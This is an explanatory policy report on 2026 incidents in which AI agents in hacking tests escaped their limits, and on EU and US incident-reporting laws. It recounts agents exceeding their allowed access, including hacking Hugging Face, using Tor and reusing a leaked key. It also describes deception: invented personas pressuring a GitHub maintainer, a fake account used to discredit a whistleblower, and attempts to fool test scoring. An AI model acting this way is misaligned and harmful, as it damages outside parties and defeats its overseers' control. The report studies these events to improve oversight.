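While Anthropic was reviewing its transcripts, models were misbehaving in another evaluator's tests. On 25 July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began a routine hacking test. It deliberately gave the models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It told them which simulated networks to attack, but not what they were allowed to do on the internet.

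On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The staff running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

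The institute then reviewed all 122 runs. It found 19 actions, in ten of the runs, that were against real people or organisations or outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept its code. AISI found no evidence of harm.

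Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, also recognised the attack. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that he warned the maintainer that the code contained malware, and that the agent used a fake account to try to discredit him. The agent was still running at that point, so Demir knew the code was dangerous before AISI shut down the test. But he had no obvious way to find out that a British government laboratory was behind it. Hugging Face had been in the same position two weeks earlier.

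AISI found a connection between two developers' agents that neither developer would have found easily. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents reused the accounts and files it had left. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access key that another developer's agent had left in public. OpenAI might have noticed its model using the key, but it would have needed the other developer's records, or AISI's, to learn whose agent had left it.

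| | Irregular | AISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Share of runs in which models acted against outsiders or broke the test's limits | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations | 10 of 122 |
| Time from first known incident to discovery | About six months | Three days |
| Who discovered it | A customer | Its own security team |
| Time from learning of the problem to telling OpenAI | Two days | Six days |
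| Number of incidents in its first public account | Not given | 19 actions in ten runs |

AISI discovered the problem sooner mainly because it was monitoring the traffic leaving its own network. Its job was also easier, because staff could check all 122 runs and problems occurred in about one in twelve. Irregular ran thousands of simulations for several customers, and problems were hundreds of times rarer.

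AISI was also fortunate. Its software was designed to catch general security problems, not to monitor tests as they ran, and it raised an alert because this agent happened to use Tor to get round GitHub's restrictions. AISI accepts that purpose-built monitoring could have caught or blocked the behaviour sooner.

The institute's account was also much fuller than Irregular's. One week after the alert, it published a technical report with the number of runs and actions and the names of both developers' models. OpenAI's post on the same day referred only to "another lab". AISI does not depend on developers' fees and was describing its own test, so it had less reason to let each developer choose when to speak.

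### Six days before OpenAI heard

AISI was slower than Irregular to tell OpenAI, though. It stopped the tests on 28 July, told OpenAI on Monday 3 August and published the next day. It has not explained the delay, and neither AISI nor Anthropic has given the date when Anthropic heard.

The investigation may explain part of the delay. The first alert concerned Mythos 5, and OpenAI's model had misbehaved in only one of its 35 runs, so AISI may have found that run later, while reviewing the rest. AISI had allowed the models to use the internet, so it also had to decide which actions broke the rules. The delay also included a weekend. AISI may have preferred to give OpenAI a complete account shortly before publication instead of a partial one on the first day.

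None of this put AISI's own tests at further risk, because AISI had already stopped them. The danger was at any other evaluators testing GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and reduced safeguards, and OpenAI could warn them only once it knew there was a problem. A one-line message on 28 July, reporting an incident in a test that included an OpenAI model, would have been enough for OpenAI to ask them to pause.

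Mixpanel similarly waited until it had the details before giving OpenAI the stolen data in 2025. Investigators want to be accurate before they alarm anyone, but the recipient of an early warning can often act usefully on very little information and can stand down if the warning is wrong.

### What the companies have changed

On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review how it works with outside testers, including "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes". It also planned to bring together evaluators, government institutes and other developers to agree on shared practices.

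Anthropic paused external hacking tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new conditions, which it published on 31 August. It has asked every organisation that tests these models with reduced safeguards to commit to the conditions. Evaluators should keep tests offline by default and confirm this before each one starts. They should also let the model try to escape under close supervision, check that the task has a solution, and state which systems the model may attack. Software should monitor each run in real time, and alert a person and end the run if the model goes outside its limits.

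These conditions would very likely have prevented the incidents at Irregular. But the published version sets no deadline for an evaluator to tell Anthropic about a problem, and does not mention telling other developers that use the same evaluator. Anthropic's private contracts may cover both. If they don't, the next evaluator to find a fault that affects several developers will have to decide for itself whom to tell and when, as Irregular did.

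METR can now compare several of these events. It had already examined the Hugging Face intrusion for OpenAI, and AISI was negotiating with METR over a review of AISI's own incident. METR has also signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents over at least eight weeks. Anthropic will let its staff share confidential information and has agreed to provide transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which OpenAI did not do for the Hugging Face review. But the agreement covers Anthropic's models, not the Google, Meta and OpenAI models that got out through the same contractor.

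Irregular disconnected its tests from the internet and did not plan to restore access until it had a new way of containing models, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. Lahav has since argued that some tests need controlled internet access, because a model's abilities are hard to measure in unrealistic conditions. The company has increased its manual checks of what models do and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

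Irregular does not seem to have lost business over the affair. Its co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes that it had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had become stronger (*Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm*, 2026). Nevo has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI and Anthropic had also announced in August that they were continuing to work with the company. If he is right, an evaluator can admit to a serious fault without losing its customers, at least when few others can do the work and one of the customers found the fault first.

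Irregular has also called for organisations to coordinate more clearly after an incident, with rules agreed in advance for sharing evidence such as transcripts. These measures could address the problem it faced in August, when it knew about cases involving four developers and the public knew about three. It plans to include its recommendations in a white paper on running hacking tests safely, which it first promised in early August. By 3 November it had not announced a publication date.

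## What the law requires of each party

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on reporting AI incidents, but those laws put the duty on companies that develop models or that sell or use finished AI products. Irregular knew of incidents at four developers that had a common cause, and none of these laws required it to tell anybody.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed reporting rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The Act distinguishes a system's "provider", which puts it on the market or into use under its own name, from its "deployer", which uses it at work. An event is a serious incident if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical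 infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The current text in the European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (a product-safety regulator) in the country where the incident happened. The report is due as soon as the provider finds a reasonable likelihood that its system was involved in causing the incident, and at most 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or for a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries. The provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later.

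Under the amended Article 26(5), reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duty. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the Commission's draft guidance would let the deployer wait only 24 hours for an answer. Deployers that control the system's logs must keep them for at least six months, so a business that stopped a developer from storing its conversations would still need its own record.

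The tenfold dose that a nurse caught in time would not be a serious incident, because nobody came to harm. But under Article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people must tell the provider and the authority without undue delay and stop using it, even if no harm has occurred. The EU's law on medical devices defines serious incidents more broadly, including events that might have led to a patient's death. If the chatbot counted as a medical device, its manufacturer might have to report the near miss under that law. Article 73 would then cover only breaches of fundamental rights.

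This arrangement leaves a gap when businesses use a model through an API. The clinics built their own app, so if it were high-risk, they would probably be its provider as well as its deployer. They would have to report a serious incident to a regulator, but neither article would require them to tell the company that trained the model. That company might keep serving the same faulty model to hundreds of other clinics.

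### What suppliers and customers must tell each other

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it to agree in writing what information, access and help the supplier will give, so that the provider can comply with the Act. The contract could also require each party to notify the other of incidents, but the article does not require this. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts.

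Schnurr's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) examines how this would work in practice. He wrote it for CERRE, a research centre whose corporate members include Microsoft and Apple. In one example, a business uses a model through a cloud company's marketplace. The business has a contract with the cloud company but may have none with the model's developer or with the firm whose data was used to adapt the model. News of a fault would then have to pass through the cloud company, which may not have read any of the conversations with the model.

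AI agents make this harder still. An agent may call a search engine or another web service while running, and the service's owner may not know that it has become part of a high-risk system. Schnurr doubts that providers could easily get written agreements from such services. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but a free-to-use website does not usually have an open-source licence, and Schnurr leaves open whether the duty should apply to it.

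Schnurr also warns that suppliers who find their duties vague or excessive may stop selling to high-risk businesses. Similarly, some divisions of General Electric refused orders in the 1970s that invoked the nuclear reporting rule. Schnurr proposes flexible guidance with worked examples, which should reduce the uncertainty but leaves much for the company with more bargaining power to decide.

Article 25(2) applies when a business turns another provider's general-purpose AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must cooperate with the new provider and, under the amended text, this includes telling it about "known limitations and failure modes". The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which may take only a sentence in the terms of service.

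Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give businesses that build on those models up-to-date documentation of what the models can and cannot do, whether or not the resulting system is high-risk. This should help the clinics decide whether to trust a model with doses. The article does not require developers to tell the clinics about each failure, or the clinics to report failures back.

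### What the EU postponed to 2027 and 2028

Most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU delayed them through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

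The postponement covers Articles 25 and 26. Article 73 is in a different chapter and has formally applied since August 2026, as Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules that define them, so it will probably have no practical effect until December 2027. Even then, most systems already on the market will be exempt until their makers significantly change the design.

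The EU did not postpone Article 53 or the reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models. The reporting duty is the most relevant to the incidents of 2026.

### Makers of the most capable models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. The makers of these models must "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

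Article 55's only deadline is "without undue delay". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets more exact deadlines for developers that sign it. They have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Signatories must also give users, businesses and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents to them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code. Meta declined to in July 2025, but Article 55 still applies to it.

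OpenAI learned on 20 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so the five-day limit would have run out on 25 July. Its responders had found on 5 July that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. If that was also a serious cybersecurity breach, a report was due by 10 July, the day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. A report probably would not have prevented the intrusion, since the AI Office had no enforcement powers yet and no particular reason to expect an attack on Hugging Face. But writing one might have led OpenAI's staff to examine the agents' activity more closely.

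### OpenAI's report to the AI Office

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face intrusion. It did not report two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, they visited RubyGems, an online library of software, in May. Independent researchers revealed the RubyGems visit in September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had carried out harmless tasks there and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the rest.

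Euractiv said that EU rules required the missing RubyGems report, but that the law is unclear about how serious an incident has to be to be reported. It suggested that OpenAI might be reading the duty narrowly. A narrow reading is possible because most of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident are severe. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that even the Hugging Face intrusion did not kill or injure anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding.

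The other dispute is over the AI Act's exemption for testing. Article 2(8), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". OpenAI meant to confine its test to the laboratory, but the agents escaped into the real world. MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and lawyers were asking whether the EU should amend the law to deal with such escapes.

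Küsters concluded in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption probably puts the intrusion outside the reporting rules. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* pointed out that one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so its maker had a duty to report serious incidents. The Commission took a broader view, telling Soares (2026) for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that developers' duties last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement.

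The Act gives the Commission's position some support. One of its recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". But the binding definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

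*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One of Anthropic's cases, for example, involved only an internal research model, so the argument that works for GPT-5.6 Sol does not apply. If a court rejected the Commission's broad reading, Anthropic would have had no duty to report the break-in to the AI Office, even though it affected a real company, as the Hugging Face incident did.

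Without waiting for a court to decide, the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after finding the documents each had handed over voluntarily insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in late November the Office was still asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Office is also asking about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

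### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires a "frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will set a 72-hour limit when they take effect at the start of 2027.

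*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that all three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to bring it out, and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

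In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether the Hugging Face intrusion met these conditions. They thought it arguably met the test condition, since ExploitGym was meant to elicit hacking skills, not an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, because the agents might simply have used every available means to finish the task. They considered the risk of catastrophe the hardest condition to meet, since the intrusion had caused little financial harm and no injuries.

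Later evidence has strengthened the case for a report, though not decisively. METR and Redwood Research found in August that the agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool the test's scoring. That looks like an attempt to deceive OpenAI, but a lawyer could reply that scoring is neither a control nor monitoring. The last condition concerns catastrophic risk, which California defines to include cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight. Still, one such break-in may fall well short of showing that a billion-dollar attack had become much more likely. Fischer and Presta, writing at the end of November, thought that no AI breakout had clearly met the definition.

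These laws therefore share a weakness with the nuclear rule, under which Babcock & Wilcox's staff had to decide that something was a safety hazard before they reported it. A developer may have to investigate for weeks to learn whether its model was deceiving anyone. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce that information, so it makes little sense to require the information before a report is made.

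California also has to accept reports from members of the public. Hugging Face could have used this channel in July, as could the student who recognised the attack from the UK AI Security Institute's test. But a report must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which is hard for a victim who doesn't know whose model attacked it or what the model was supposed to be doing. The law also protects certain developers' employees who warn about catastrophic risks, but not workers at outside testing firms or data vendors.

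| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | In effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | In practice from December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Serious incident, or reason to think normal use is dangerous | Provider and authority | Immediately; "without undue delay" for a danger | From December 2027 |
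| AI Act, Article 55 | Maker of a model with systemic risk | Serious incident | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Critical safety incident | State office for AI oversight | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
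| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | State authorities | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

### Laws that already make suppliers speak up

Data protection law has a much simpler rule for suppliers. Under Article 33(2) of the GDPR, a company that handles personal data on another's behalf must tell that customer about a breach "without undue delay" after becoming aware of it. The customer must then normally inform the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, the supplier should tell the customer without waiting to assess the risk, because that assessment is the customer's responsibility.

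This avoids the problem with Bert Dunn's memo at Babcock & Wilcox, because a supplier only has to recognise that somebody has lost, altered or seen personal data without permission. The rule would probably have applied to Mixpanel, which took 16 days to send OpenAI the stolen data. A supplier can give a short warning and send the details later, so whether Mixpanel complied depends largely on when it first told OpenAI that it was investigating.

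The EU's NIS2 directive covers cybersecurity in important industries and applies to cloud hosts above a certain size. These hosts must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month after that. Where appropriate, they must also tell customers whose service the incident is likely to affect. An incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption or considerable damage. Reporting near misses is optional.

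DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of banks and other financial firms, also uses contracts. A bank must report a major computer incident to its regulator within four hours of classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If a supplier supports one of the bank's critical functions, the contract must require the supplier to tell the bank about developments that could seriously affect the service. The AI Act also requires a contract with suppliers, but it lets the companies decide whether that contract covers incidents.

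From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act required software makers to report flaws in their products that attackers were actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The duty began two months too late to cover the flaw in JFrog's software that OpenAI's agents used. It might not have applied anyway, because it covers flaws that a "malicious actor" exploits in a system without the owner's permission. OpenAI owned the system, and it is unclear whether its own misbehaving agents would count as a malicious actor.

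In the United States, a listed company must disclose a material cybersecurity incident even if it happened on a supplier's computers, provided that the company uses them and the incident endangers its own systems or data. When the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted this rule in 2023, it said companies generally need not make enquiries beyond their normal channels with suppliers. A company can therefore remain unaware of an incident if its contracts don't require suppliers to report it. However, under a 2024 amendment to a separate rule, Regulation S-P, brokers and investment firms must make sure that their service providers notify them of a breach of customer information within 72 hours.

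None of the securities rules would have clearly required Google to disclose that Gemini had entered three companies' systems. The incident endangered other people's data, not Google's. Google told the public only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

No federal law clearly requires American developers to report AI breakouts, as Fischer and Presta note. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it.

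According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would also require developers to report any event that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. They would also have to report a model that sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its abilities or actions from monitoring, or escaped its developer's control. The duty would apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses).

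The sponsors cited the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the danger, yet their bill might not have required OpenAI to report it, because the bill exempts structured tests and ExploitGym was one. OpenAI could argue that everything its agents did during the run was part of testing, while a regulator could answer that the test ended when the agents left the test environment. The draft is dated 13 July, before anyone outside the companies knew of the intrusion, so the sponsors may not have had such a case in mind when they wrote the exemption.

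California's exemption is narrower, because it applies only to tests designed to bring out the deception in question. If regulators read the bill literally, it would exempt most of the 2026 break-ins, including those in Irregular's tests. The bill might still cover what OpenAI's agents did in May, because they were working on ordinary training tasks, and training is not obviously "structured testing".

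A sensible reason for the exemption is that developers routinely provoke bad behaviour in tests. If they had to report every instance to the government, officials would receive thousands of useless reports and developers might test less. But that reason applies only while the effects stay inside the test.

The bill had not become law by the end of November. If both chambers have not passed it by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. An earlier proposal, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act of 2024, dealt mostly with voluntary reporting and lapsed the same way.

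### The duties applied to 2026

The table applies these laws to companies involved in the incidents, with the clinics representing an API customer. Private contracts may add duties, but most of these contracts are secret.

| Party | Clear duty | Arguable duty | No duty under these laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer (OpenAI) | Report serious incidents involving its released models to the AI Office | Report the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office and to California | Warn the victim, other developers or other users of the same contractor |
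| Testing contractor (Irregular) | None | None that is evident | Tell a regulator, the victims or its other customers about a faulty test |
| Cloud host (Modal) | Tell customers about a breach of personal data it holds for them, where the GDPR applies | Report misuse of one customer's sandbox as a significant incident under NIS2 | Report what an AI agent does on a rented machine |
| Affected platform (Hugging Face) | Report a breach of personal data that puts people at risk, where the GDPR applies | Report the intrusion itself under the GDPR or NIS2 | Report that the attacker was an AI model |
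| API customer (the clinics) | None under the AI Act until December 2027 at the earliest | Report a dangerous error under medical-device law | Tell the model's developer |
| Data vendor (Anthropic's labelling firms) | Tell the developer about a breach of personal data, where the GDPR applies | None that is evident | Tell the developer about weak screening, bad data or misuse of a model |
| Investor (Google, as a shareholder in Anthropic) | None | Disclose an incident that is material to its own shareholders | Pass on a warning about the developer |

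The law's clearest duties fall on the developer, though even these depend on disputed definitions. Irregular has no such duties, and neither did the UK AI Security Institute when it waited six days to tell OpenAI. If all four developers had reported separately to the AI Office, its staff might have noticed that the same contractor appeared in each report. But the developers would first have had to notice their incidents, and two of the four learned of theirs from Irregular.

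The victims also relied on others to inform them voluntarily. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government after discovering that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The AI Act would have allowed OpenAI to report the breach to a regulator in Brussels without telling the Australian government.

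A victim's own legal duties can also depend on when it learns of an incident. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company during one of Irregular's tests. If the GDPR covered that company, it had 72 hours to report the breach after learning of it. None of the AI laws set a deadline for Anthropic to tell the company.

Most of the deadlines start only when a company discovers an incident or becomes aware of it. OpenAI's logs explicitly described the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, but California's 15-day period could not begin until somebody at the company understood what had happened. Nobody read the transcripts of Anthropic's January 2026 incident until August. Article 55 is stricter because it requires developers to "keep track of" serious incidents as well as report them, and the code requires its signatories to look for them in outside sources such as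 press reports and research papers. A developer that never checks its own test transcripts could therefore break the EU's rule even if it reports every incident it knows about.

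## Who should have to report: the competing proposals

California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research centre GovAI. Kara wants reporting laws to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. The laws would then cover most of the events of 2026, but they would not settle which of the companies involved should have to report them.

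A law could require only the developer to report an incident, or require every company that learns of it to report. Reports could go to a neutral body that compares cases from different companies, or an independent board could demand everyone's records after an incident. Lawmakers could instead create no new duties and rely on lawsuits and insurance. NIST, the American standards agency, held a workshop on AI incidents in May with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work, and the list does not mention evaluators.

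### How well reporting triggers work

Whoever has the duty to report must first recognise a reportable event. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built a flowchart of eight criteria, borrowing from AI laws and fields such as public health and banking. The flowchart sorts incidents into those that need international coordination ("escalate"), those that other countries should at least hear about ("alert") and those that need no international response ("discard").

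The flowchart's first questions are whether AI was a cause and whether existing rules exclude the field concerned, such as military use. A few dangers then qualify for immediate escalation, including the theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control, even if nobody has been harmed. For other incidents, the questions are whether earlier ones had the same cause, how severe the harm is, and whether it is spreading across borders or is irreversible. The last question is whether a near miss has exposed a weakness that other systems might share.

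The researchers applied the flowchart to ten incidents, checking where it would have flagged each one and on what evidence. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result changed. The flowchart classified five incidents as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

The flowchart worked well for single dramatic events, such as a spying campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code. It worked less well for harm that accumulates. At one point, users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. The researchers thought one image might be a fairly minor harm, but millions together were severe. A rule applied to each incident separately would not capture that combined harm. The EU's DORA law requires banks to group computer incidents with the same cause, but California's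 SB 53 has no such provision.

The paper is not quite consistent about how well grouping solved the problem. It reports that the flowchart escalated the image case because of its severity once the examples were combined, but also that the case never reached "severe" in any single category of harm.

In one of the discarded incidents, OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The flowchart excluded the case because AI had not caused the shooting. A company can therefore have an important warning that an AI incident law does not require it to report.

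The researchers chose the ten incidents and judged the results themselves, using their own criteria. They based their criticisms of the EU and Californian laws on reading the laws in light of those results, so the study did not directly test either law. But it exposed two gaps in the available data. Some patterns show up only in data from several developers, which could share anonymised records. Others show up only in evidence from outside the AI industry. For example, intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered Russian influence campaigns that developers could not have recognised even by pooling all their data.

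The fault in Irregular's tests falls into the first gap, since it affected four developers. The Hugging Face intrusion is closer to the second, because the victim had the evidence of the crime.

### The developer reports, and contracts bind everyone else

Gomez and colleagues support mandatory reporting because developers have most of the early evidence and the least incentive to share it. Placing the duty on the developer alone is also simpler. One company answers for each model, and the regulator hears from the people who can explain and fix the fault.

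American politicians have mostly favoured this approach. On 25 June 2026 a member of the House of Representatives introduced a bill to make developers report dangerous activity by their most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026) describes what is probably the same bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about an incident, including a model's attempt to evade control or resist shutdown, and could face fines of up to $2 million. In October the White House's new task force on advanced AI said developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

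Everyone else would have a notification clause in their contracts. An evaluator, for example, might have 24 hours to tell the developer that a model had contacted an outside system, and a cloud host might have to pass on complaints about the developer's agents. Each company would put the same clause in its contracts with its own suppliers, so that a warning could pass up the supply chain.

The drawback is that the only company with a legal duty to report also has the most to lose from reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical American industries and gives examples of companies exploiting loose definitions. When car-safety regulators did not clearly specify which documents they wanted, manufacturers gave confusing answers and denied that problems were related to safety. Some state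 data-breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies then did not report thefts in which the intruder had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

But their comparison also supports the proposal. Identity-theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general. By one estimate, 90% of the reports in a large Food and Drug Administration database come from manufacturers that have to file them. Giving the lead company a clear duty to report evidently produces a lot of reports, even if some companies evade it.

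A harder problem is that the developer may be slow to notice an incident. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A shorter deadline for reporting detected incidents would have saved a few days, but most of the delay came before Anthropic detected the tip.

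Contracts also bind only the companies that sign them. Hugging Face had no contract that would have led it to suspect OpenAI's test, and a developer that publishes its model's weights may have no relationship with the people who run them. Matias and Zhang argue for independent reporting partly because of open models in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026). They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models could power a worm, a self-spreading program, that adapts as it moves from one device to another.

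### Every party that learns of a serious event reports it

A wider reporting duty would cover companies that see what the developer misses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that some signals of AI incidents are spread across partners, cloud providers and businesses that build on a model, so no single company can see them all. Automated monitoring would not fill the gap. In a study of generative-AI cloud services that the paper cites, people, not software, reported 38.3% of incidents.

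Wei and Heim describe how this works for farm pesticides, which can harm the people who spray them as well as people far away. Farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres pass information to a network of state and federal agencies. For AI, such a system could also take reports from journalists and the public. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this "citizen reporting" and in 2024 proposed combining it with mandatory and voluntary reports.

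Companies would need legal protection before they could report freely. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a proposal from the same year, recommended shielding developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting system, with penalties for deliberate or negligent misreporting. Kara's brief also recommends trying out such protections, known as safe harbours. An evaluator would also need protection from its contract with the developer, which may forbid disclosure. The law could make a confidentiality clause unenforceable against an honest report to the authority, while still letting the developer sue if the evaluator gave the same material to a newspaper.

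Some evidence suggests that legal protection for incident reports encourages reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers could not obtain the report in a lawsuit. The survey did not measure whether they actually reported more. But people in several industries give fear of liability as a reason for keeping quiet about incidents, and some companies keep fewer records in case a court sees them later.

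A safe harbour could also protect too much. Hoefer points out that the most useful reports explain what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is also what an injured person's lawyer would want. A sensible compromise would protect the report but not the underlying evidence. If the clinics' chatbot injured a patient, the patient's lawyer could not use the report made to the regulator but could still obtain the transcript.

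### Duplicate reports and a form that avoids them

If a dozen companies must report the same event, an agency may receive a dozen incomplete accounts of it. American cybersecurity rules illustrate the risk of duplicate reporting. Wei and Heim count 22 federal agencies with at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes how one cyber incident at a utility company can require reports to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition.

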